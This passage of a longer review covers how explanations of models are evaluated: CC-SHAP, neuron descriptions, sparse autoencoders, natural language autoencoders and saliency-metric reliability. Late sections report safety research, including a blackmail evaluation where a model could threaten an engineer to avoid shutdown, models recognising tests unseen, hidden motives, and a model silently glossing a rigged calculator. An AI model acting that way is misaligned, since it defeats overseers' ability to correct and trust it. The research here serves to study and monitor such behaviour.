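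Guo and colleagues say that their training goal provides a theoretical "ground truth". They prove that an explanation whose summed attributions track the effect of every possible removal would be optimal on all ten scores, but the proof assumes that such an explanation exists. None exists for the function max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1·x₃ with the input (1, 1, 1). Removing x₂ alone has no effect and removing x₃ alone lowers the output by 0.1, so x₃ needs a higher attribution than x₂. But removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, while removing x₁ and x₃ together lowers it by 0.1, so x₂ needs a higher attribution than x₃. No three numbers can meet both conditions. The same problem can arise whenever one feature can substitute for another, as synonyms do in a review.

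Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained an explainer called AHA directly on the deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels by importance provides no gradient for training, so they replaced the sort with a smooth approximation. To keep AHA from learning to exploit weaknesses of the classifier, they ranked squares of the picture rather than single pixels during training, varied the size and position of the squares, and penalised isolated bright spots.

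On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, AHA had a deletion score of 0.138, where lower is better. The strongest competitor, TIS, which removes groups of image patches, had 0.142. TIS did better on insertion, with 0.638 against AHA's 0.611. When Schinagl and colleagues let AHA train for three more steps on each test picture before explaining it, AHA overtook TIS on insertion with 0.649, and its deletion score improved to 0.122. Those steps optimised a close approximation of the evaluation scores on the same picture, so the improvement mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

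Schinagl and colleagues call deletion and insertion "proxy measures" of quality and also report gains on other tests, including one that compares the maps with outlines of the objects. AHA's training did not use the outlines, so they provide a more independent test than another deletion score. But, like bounding boxes, they may not mark what the classifier used.

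## SHAP used to check a language model's account of its own answer

A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer in ordinary sentences, but the explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, check such explanations with SHAP. They calculate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two. The SHAP attributions serve as the reference here, though attributions are usually what researchers test.

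Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, had tried something similar with gradients. They trained T5, a text-generating model, to return a label and a reason for it. Hiding the input words with the largest gradients for the label and retraining the model worsened its reasons more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words with the largest gradients for the reasons likewise worsened the labels. They first checked the gradients by confirming that hiding the words ranked highest for the label worsened the label itself more than hiding random words did. Parcalabescu and Frank instead justify SHAP by its mathematical properties.

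### How CC-SHAP compares an answer with its explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank call their measure CC-SHAP. It works on tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes, and has four steps:

1. Calculate the Shapley value φ of each input token for the answer, using the probability of the answer as the payoff.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
3. Divide each Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values for that output token, so that rⱼ = φⱼ / Σᵢ|φᵢ|. Average the results over the explanation's tokens, and over the answer's if it has several.
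4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two resulting profiles.

A score of 1 means the input tokens contributed in the same proportions to the answer and the explanation. A score of −1 means the tokens that made the answer more likely made the explanation less likely, to the same degree.

Suppose the input is "sometimes tedious film", and the model answers "negative" and explains "boring film". The Shapley values below are made up.

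| | sometimes | tedious | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for "negative" | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| **Answer profile** | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values for "boring" | 0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| The same, normalised | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values for "film" | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| The same, normalised | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Explanation profile** | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The CC-SHAP score is 0.84. If the explanation had been just "boring", the score would have been 0.99. Adding "film" makes the explanation more grammatical and no less true, but lowers the score.

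Normalising also gives every token of the explanation the same weight. The model can often predict a word such as "is" from the words it has just written, so the input contributes little to that prediction. After normalisation, those small contributions count as much as the larger contributions to "boring". Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for the rare tokens to which the input contributes almost nothing.

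### Eleven models and five tasks

Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with seven existing tests on eleven open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. Some of the tests apply to explanations that follow the answer and others to a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers, while CC-SHAP applies to both.

The table gives some results for e-SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The percentages are the shares of explanations that passed each test, and the CC-SHAP scores are averages.

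| Test | An explanation passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | inserting words in the input doesn't change the answer, or the explanation mentions them | 65% | 52% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Biasing features | a misleading hint doesn't change the answer, or the reasoning mentions it | 1% | 38% | 1% | 47% | 100% |
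| Early answering | cutting the reasoning short changes the answer | 53% | 27% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | replacing the reasoning with dots changes the answer | 57% | 27% | 25% | 38% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | an error inserted in the reasoning changes the answer | 58% | 18% | 13% | 26% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | rewording the reasoning doesn't change the answer | 47% | 71% | 67% | 59% | 100% |
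| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | – | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | – | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA 2 7B, the share that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, the oldest and weakest model, gave the same answers regardless of hints or changes to its reasoning, so it got a perfect score on tests that require the answer to stay the same and zero on those that require it to change.

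CC-SHAP agreed most often with counterfactual edits, but the agreement was weak. Their correlation reached 0.1 in only 23 of the 55 combinations of model and task, and never exceeded 0.42.

The clearest difference was between base models and their chat versions, which are further trained to follow instructions. For LLaMA 2 and Mistral, explanations given after the answer had a higher average CC-SHAP score in the chat version on every task. The base versions' averages were always below zero, while the chat versions' averages were nearly always above zero but never above 0.25. The Falcon models showed no clear pattern.

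Parcalabescu and Frank found no relationship between a model's size and its self-consistency. By contrast, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which used a set of related counterfactual tests, found that scores improved with size within each family of models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. But we can't tell from either result whether larger models' explanations are more faithful unless we know which test tracks faithfulness.

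The tests are only loosely connected, since training a model to do well on one does not always raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to improve on one of the four tests that alter the chain of thought, then measured the other three. Scores on the other tests rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

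### Whether consistency is necessary

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure only whether a model's behaviour is consistent, not whether its explanations are faithful. They call this property self-consistency and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could use different parts of its network to answer and to explain, and still give a coherent account. They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect who hasn't contradicted himself may still do so at the next question.

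"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" presents CC-SHAP as a step closer to measuring faithfulness because it measures how the input contributes to each output and needs no specially edited inputs. But SHAP does edit the input, by hiding tokens, and it measures only how the output probabilities change, so CC-SHAP also tests the model from the outside.

A high CC-SHAP score isn't enough to show that an explanation is faithful, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the explanation means. Suppose a model calls a review negative because of the word "tedious", but explains, "I ignored the word tedious." The model could hardly have written this if the word had not been in the review, so "tedious" may dominate the SHAP profiles of both the answer and the explanation. The score would then be high even though the explanation is the opposite of the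 truth.

A high score probably isn't necessary, because explaining is a different task from answering. In a multiple-choice question, the answer "B" depends on the letters that label the options, but the explanation may not need them. An answer may depend a little on every sentence of a long report, while a good explanation names only the most important one. If an explanation correctly gives "tedious" as the reason, we would expect the explanation to depend on that word, but not in the same proportion as the answer does. Wiegreffe and colleagues required only this weaker connection.

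Other tests do depend on what the explanation means. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts something into the input and requires the explanation to mention it if, and only if, it changed the answer. Such a test needs a rule for what counts as a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automatic methods to the same chains of thought. The share judged to acknowledge a hint was 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%, depending on the method, and one model ranked first by one method and seventh by another. CC-SHAP avoids this problem only because it ignores the explanation's meaning.

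A more recent test intervenes on the model's internals, as Parcalabescu and Frank had wanted. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one step of its chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues point out that this can test only what the chain of thought mentions, so it would miss an influence that isn't mentioned.

Researchers have not always distinguished self-consistency from faithfulness. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) lists CC-SHAP among its faithfulness metrics but describes it as a measure of self-consistency. Sun and colleagues treat a higher CC-SHAP score as a sign of greater faithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) is more cautious, stating that there is no "gold metric" when the model's true reasoning is unknown and that existing metrics are only proxies.

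### What a low score means if SHAP is wrong

CC-SHAP compares two SHAP profiles, and either could be wrong. If SHAP makes the same error in both, perhaps because the model responds oddly to inputs with missing words, the profiles may look more alike than they should. Unrelated errors make them look less alike. A low score can mean that the model relied on different input words when answering and when explaining, or that SHAP failed to identify the words it relied on.

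Sampling is one possible source of error. An input of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ subsets, and Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the Shapley values from about 100 of them. Suppose the true profiles are identical, but each estimate contains independent random errors whose overall size is k times that of the true profile. For long inputs, the expected score is then roughly

CC-SHAP ≈ 1 / (1 + k²)

If the errors are as large as the true profile, a perfectly consistent explanation scores about 0.5. If they are three times as large, it scores about 0.1, a typical score for the chat models.

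Parcalabescu and Frank report that CC-SHAP scores varied little over three runs on one task, which they attribute to nearly equal input contributions each time. This suggests that sampling may not be the main problem, although the reported scores are averages over 100 examples. Random errors would push scores towards zero, so they can't explain why the base models averaged below zero. But an error built into SHAP would recur in every run. The base and chat versions might also differ in how they react to hidden tokens, not only in how they explain themselves.

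Here too, repeated runs would provide a baseline. If two profiles of the same answer have a similarity of only 0.2, an explanation that scores 0.15 is about as consistent with the answer as the method can detect.

Replacing SHAP with another attribution method shows how much the choice of reference method matters. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) used LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients because CC-SHAP took more than four minutes per example. They collected about 428,000 explanations for 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions, usually five per answer. The table gives average scores for one model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on the ECQA set of common-sense questions.

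| Attribution method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The model looks more consistent under LIME if we use cosine similarity, and more consistent under Integrated Gradients if we use rank correlation.

Admoni and colleagues also checked whether LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same explanations highest. On 10,880 ECQA questions, the two methods had the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and the overlap among their top three was about 0.6. Picking at random from five explanations would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. Someone using these scores to choose the most faithful explanation would therefore get essentially unrelated answers from the two methods.

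Admoni and colleagues then trained models to prefer the explanations that scored best. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on ECQA, the average rank correlation under LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21. Improvements under one attribution method mostly did not carry over to the others, including KernelSHAP, which suggests that the models learned something specific to each method. The researchers argue that the training did not exploit quirks of a particular method, because cosine similarity also improved, even though they trained only on rank correlation. This is weaker evidence, because both measures use the same attributions and a quirk of LIME could raise both.

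### SHAP treated as what the model does

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, rely more heavily on SHAP and describe its values as what the models "actually do". They had four open language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of financial data. They also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. To find each feature's effect according to SHAP, they correlated the feature's values with its SHAP values and counted correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

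The models' replies matched SHAP for 15% to 67% of the features, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. Guessing would match 33%. When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, average agreement ranged from 29% for Qwen 2.5 to 57% for Gemma 2. Each dataset had only 12 to 20 numerical features, so one feature could change a result by 5 to 8 percentage points.

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models cannot identify how a feature affects their classifications. But the prompt asked what impact the feature would have on the task, not how the model had used it. A model could correctly reply that higher profits make bankruptcy less likely and still handle profits badly when predicting. AlMarri and colleagues themselves suspect that the replies reflect associations with the feature names.

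The SHAP results are uncertain too. The team estimated the values from only four random orders of the features for each of 250 cases. A feature that raises the risk at both very low and very high values could have a correlation near zero and be classed as neutral, even if the model relied on it heavily. A mismatch could come from the question, from SHAP, or from a real lack of self-knowledge in the model.

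### Models whose reasons are known

Researchers can avoid relying on an attribution method by controlling the model's reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they changed one version's knowledge so that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other's so that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version. A good test should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer" for that version.

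They built four tasks this way, mostly changing the models' knowledge by adding the new facts to the prompt. They generated the explanations automatically instead of having the models write them. For the chain-of-thought versions, the table gives the share of pairs in which each test ranked the faithful explanation higher. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Task | CC-SHAP, Qwen 2.5 | CC-SHAP, Gemma 2 | Filler tokens, Qwen 2.5 | Filler tokens, Gemma 2 | Paraphrasing, Qwen 2.5 | Paraphrasing, Gemma 2 |
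|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Analogies | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Counting objects | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

No test was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, beating chance in five of the eight cases. CC-SHAP's best and worst scores were both on analogies, but they are hard to interpret because many of the explanation pairs may have been mislabeled. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by measuring which explanation in each pair the edited model assigned a higher probability. On analogies, it was the supposedly faithful one less than half the time.

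The edits worked best on fact checking, where the edited models nearly always gave the faithful explanation a higher probability, but CC-SHAP scored it higher in only 56% to 60% of pairs. This may be because the two explanations differ mainly in the job they name. Neither job appears in the question, so the question's words may contribute to both explanations in much the same way.

Counterfactual edits, the test that CC-SHAP had agreed with most often, scored 0.00 on every task. This is partly because the test returns only a pass or a fail, and a tie between two explanations counts as a failure. Still, the score means that the agreement between the two tests was no evidence that either could recognise a faithful explanation.

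Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested language models' reports of their reasons against reasons that were already known. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as someone choosing a flat. Each person had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the training examples contained the choices but not the weights. The team used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 to 0.87. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

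The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75 for preferences that had not appeared in those examples.

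Plunkett and colleagues estimated weights as LIME does, by fitting a simple model to outputs. But they had set the weights themselves, so they could check the estimates before using them to judge the reports. They tested only numerical reports about one type of decision, and a language model that can report such weights may still give misleading reasons when it explains an ordinary answer in words.

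## Neuron descriptions written and scored by language models

Researchers can have a second language model describe what the numbers inside a language model stand for, instead of asking the first model for its reasons. The first large project of this kind dealt with neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for every token the model reads, and its description might be "active on days of the week". Checking hundreds of thousands of descriptions by hand would take too long, so the researchers had a language model score them too.

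### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives some texts with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
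2. GPT-4 receives only the description and ten texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The correlation between the predicted and the real activations is the description's score.

The team used language models to write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, or when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

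Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later researchers have mostly switched to yes-or-no questions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use a typical version of this method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o mini writes a description from up to 15 texts with high activations. A separate copy of GPT-4o mini then reads the description and 100 further texts, 50 that activate the unit to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't, and judges which ones activate it. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing would give 0.5. Another version, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in each text, and the language model judges whether they are the ones that activate the unit.

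### What is circular and what is not

These tests compare predictions with measured activations, which can be obtained without an explanation method. This is a clear advantage over comparing attention weights with gradients. If the writer and the scorer make the same error about a neuron, their agreement alone can't produce a high score, because the predictions must also match the measurements.

A description can mislead a human reader even when it uses concepts that people and models share. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions. One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. If the same model writes and scores the description, it may interpret it the same way both times and predict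 the activations well, while a person who interprets it differently would predict them badly.

Blind spots shared by the model that writes the descriptions and the model that scores them should lower scores more often than raise them. Language models process tokens, not letters, and often make mistakes about spelling. A model with this weakness might fail to identify that a neuron responds to words with a certain ending. It might also fail to apply a correct description of that pattern, so a low score may reflect a limitation of the scorer.

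The choice of texts is a more serious weakness because it favours descriptions that are too broad. Of the ten texts that Bills and colleagues used to score a description, five contained the neuron's highest activations and five were random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the texts. If a share p of all texts contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

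1 − (1 − p)⁵

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the random texts include one is about 0.5%, so the faulty description nearly always gets full marks. The newer procedure uses 50 random texts, which raises the chance to about 5%, but one wrong answer among 100 lowers the score by only one percentage point.

### Looking for errors on purpose

Huang and colleagues therefore searched for errors directly. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and write a sentence containing each one. The researchers checked these sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and excluded the faulty and ambiguous ones. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description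 covered them.

On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its description, and the description covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the team paired descriptions with random neurons. The neuron described as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday in one sentence but not to Thursday in another, and the one for four-digit years responded to 1959 but not to 2003. The descriptions were much less accurate than their original scores suggested.

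Part of the gap comes from Huang and colleagues' stricter standard. They counted any positive activation, however weak, whereas OpenAI had said only that descriptions scoring 0.8 account for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations. This difference could explain some of the omissions, but not the false positives, where the neuron was not active at all.

Even a perfect description of when a neuron is active does not establish what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or help to count sentences. To test what neurons do, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between sentences. For example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should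 then output 2001.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron had this effect, so they swapped groups. For some groups, they took the neurons with the highest-scoring descriptions of the relevant concept. These groups changed the answer more often than random groups of the same size on tasks with numbers, but only about as often on most tasks, including verb tenses and capital cities. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons were active on the relevant words changed the answer much more often on every task. The layers therefore contained neurons that affected the answer, but the descriptions were little help in finding them.

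### Dictionaries from random networks

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They hope each entry, or latent, stands for one concept. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation for every token, so a language model can describe it and score the description in the same way.

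Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the weight test for saliency maps to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on three random versions of each model. One version had the weights from before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random values of the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back.

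They also added a control in which the descriptions should fail. They kept the trained weights but represented every token by new random numbers each time it appeared, so the network's input did not show which word it was. They then sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had Llama 3.1 70B write the descriptions and score them by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. This fits an earlier result, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which dictionaries from trained networks captured considerably more meaningful structure than those from random ones.

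The latents of the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, most latents were active on only one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained networks, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A random network processes the word "dog" in much the same way each time, so a latent can respond to "dog" even though the network has learned nothing. "The word dog" is then a correct description of that latent.

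The high scores for random networks may therefore be accurate, since an explanation can be right about a random network, as Yona and Greenfeld argued about saliency maps. The scores measure whether a description predicts a latent's activations. They aren't evidence that the dictionary has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average description scores fail to show that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained networks. They don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing extra, and they recommend routinely reporting random baselines.

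Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Each latent has a direction, which is the pattern it contributes to the reconstructed activations. An encoder determines when the latent is active. In one baseline, the directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The average description score for this baseline was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal training.

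This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting value, whereas two random directions in such a large space have a similarity close to 0. The encoder also trained freely, and the description score depends only on when a latent is active. In a stricter baseline, the team froze the encoder at random values and trained only the directions and the activation thresholds. About 30% of those latents scored above 0.7, which is surprisingly many for random activation patterns but far fewer than with normal training, so the description score did respond to the randomness. Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the method.

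Some researchers now doubt that the dictionaries are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons make sense without dictionaries, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata also co-authored the 2023 study by Bills and colleagues. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) lists three of Goodfire's arguments for this view, including that automatic descriptions predict how neurons behave. That argument needs the same safeguards as the older scores, including a search for false positives.

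### Translating a whole activation vector

A newer tool describes everything a layer holds at one token, instead of one neuron or latent at a time. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the layer's list of activations at one token and writes a few paragraphs of English. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to recover the list. The two networks train together to make the recovered list ĥ as close as possible to the original h, and the researchers report

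variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average list. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

As with the neuron descriptions, the original activations are measurements. But here the network that writes the explanations and the network that reconstructs the activations from them are trained together, so they could develop a private code. Something like this happened in early experiments, where some verbalizers produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin by training both networks on ordinary summaries of the text that produced the activations. To look for a hidden code, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them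 into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

An explanation whose words keep their ordinary meaning can still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text is enough to identify an activation. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name was wrong, but it would help a reconstructor pick out activations about Korean history.

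*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this distinction with a model that scored competing accounts of the same activation. The paper reports that the true account scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account in which one, two or four claims had been made false, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

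Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. Claims were true more often when they described the general theme of a text rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better explanations either. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude versions trained. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations gained more unsupported details during training, even as they became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained translators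 for the open model Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks with known answers. Every result improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the translations became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

### How researchers checked the translations

Some of the checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on other interpretability tools. They found that the explanations agreed strongly with the latents of sparse autoencoders, but latents also need descriptions and tend to capture broader concepts than those in the explanations. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to trace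 how latents influence an output, supported this account. But the graph is built from sparse-autoencoder latents, so its support isn't independent of the agreement with latents.

Other checks used the model's behaviour. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the model dropped the rabbit rhyme, most often for "mouse" or "house". However, the edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, which avoided this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd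 answers more common than adding a random direction did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

The language-switching case had the most independent check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the explanations repeatedly mentioned that language long before the model used it. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples, which they could recognise without an interpretability tool.

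The team also wanted to know whether a model recognises a safety test without writing that it does. Nobody can observe this directly, so they used what amount to metamorphic relations. Explanations should mention testing more often for test transcripts than for ordinary use, and less often when the test prompts look more realistic. They should also mention it more often when the researchers push the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and less often when they push them away from it. The results changed as expected, though several differences for the realistic prompts were small enough to be noise. In 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations mentioned testing in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model had never written that it recognised a test.

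These relations would also hold if the verbalizer recognised test-like text from the activations, even if the model did not use that information. The explanations also missed some of what the model wrote in the blackmail evaluation, in which a model could threaten an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model wrote about being tested more often than the explanations mentioned it, and even the explanations for tokens next to such a remark gave no sign of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the low count to sampling only 50 tokens from each long response, and advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

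In an auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, so the correct answer was known. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with the translations, but without access to the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other interpretability tools but no translations, it succeeded in less than 3%.

Bazzani and Mossing checked translations against the model's own behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. A language model then judged from the translation alone whether the mark had caused the error. Its accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of the team's changes to the method raised it much. Bazzani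 and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which translations and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

They had more success reducing false claims. For the last 50 training steps, a language model judge checked the explanations against the text and rewarded true claims, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge could check claims about the text, but not claims about the explained model's reasoning.

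Anthropic advises reading the translations for recurring themes and confirming important findings with independent methods. It has used the translations in safety audits before releasing models, and some of its production monitors are now based on them. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's output may miss more. However, Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the translation tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

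## Testing the scores with other scores, and whether the regress ends

Researchers use scores such as deletion and insertion to choose between explainers, so a faulty score can lead them to pick the wrong explainer. But nobody knows how faithful an explanation of an ordinary model is, or therefore what score it should get. Several teams have therefore tested the scores indirectly, much as others test explainers. These tests also need a justification, which may need its own. Philosophers use the term "regress" for a chain in which every justification depends on another.

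### Reliability tests from psychology

A psychological test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a test can be consistently wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had no correct saliency maps to check the scores against, so they measured the scores' reliability instead of their validity. They compared the network to a patient, each explainer to a test, and each picture to a psychologist who gives the patient all the tests.

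The table shows made-up scores for three explainers, with each explainer's rank for each picture in brackets. The last column shows a different score for explainer A's maps.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C | Explainer A, other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.9 (1st) | 0.7 (2nd) | 0.5 (3rd) | 0.3 |
| Picture 2 | 0.6 (1st) | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.4 (3rd) | 0.5 |
| Picture 3 | 0.2 (2nd) | 0.3 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.8 |

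Inter-rater reliability is high if the explainers rank in the same order on every picture. In the example, A and B switch places on picture 3. Inter-method reliability is high if the explainers do well and badly on the same pictures. It is high here, because all three score highest on picture 1 and lowest on picture 3. Internal consistency is high if different scores for the same property agree. Here they conflict, because the other score ranks A's maps in the opposite order.

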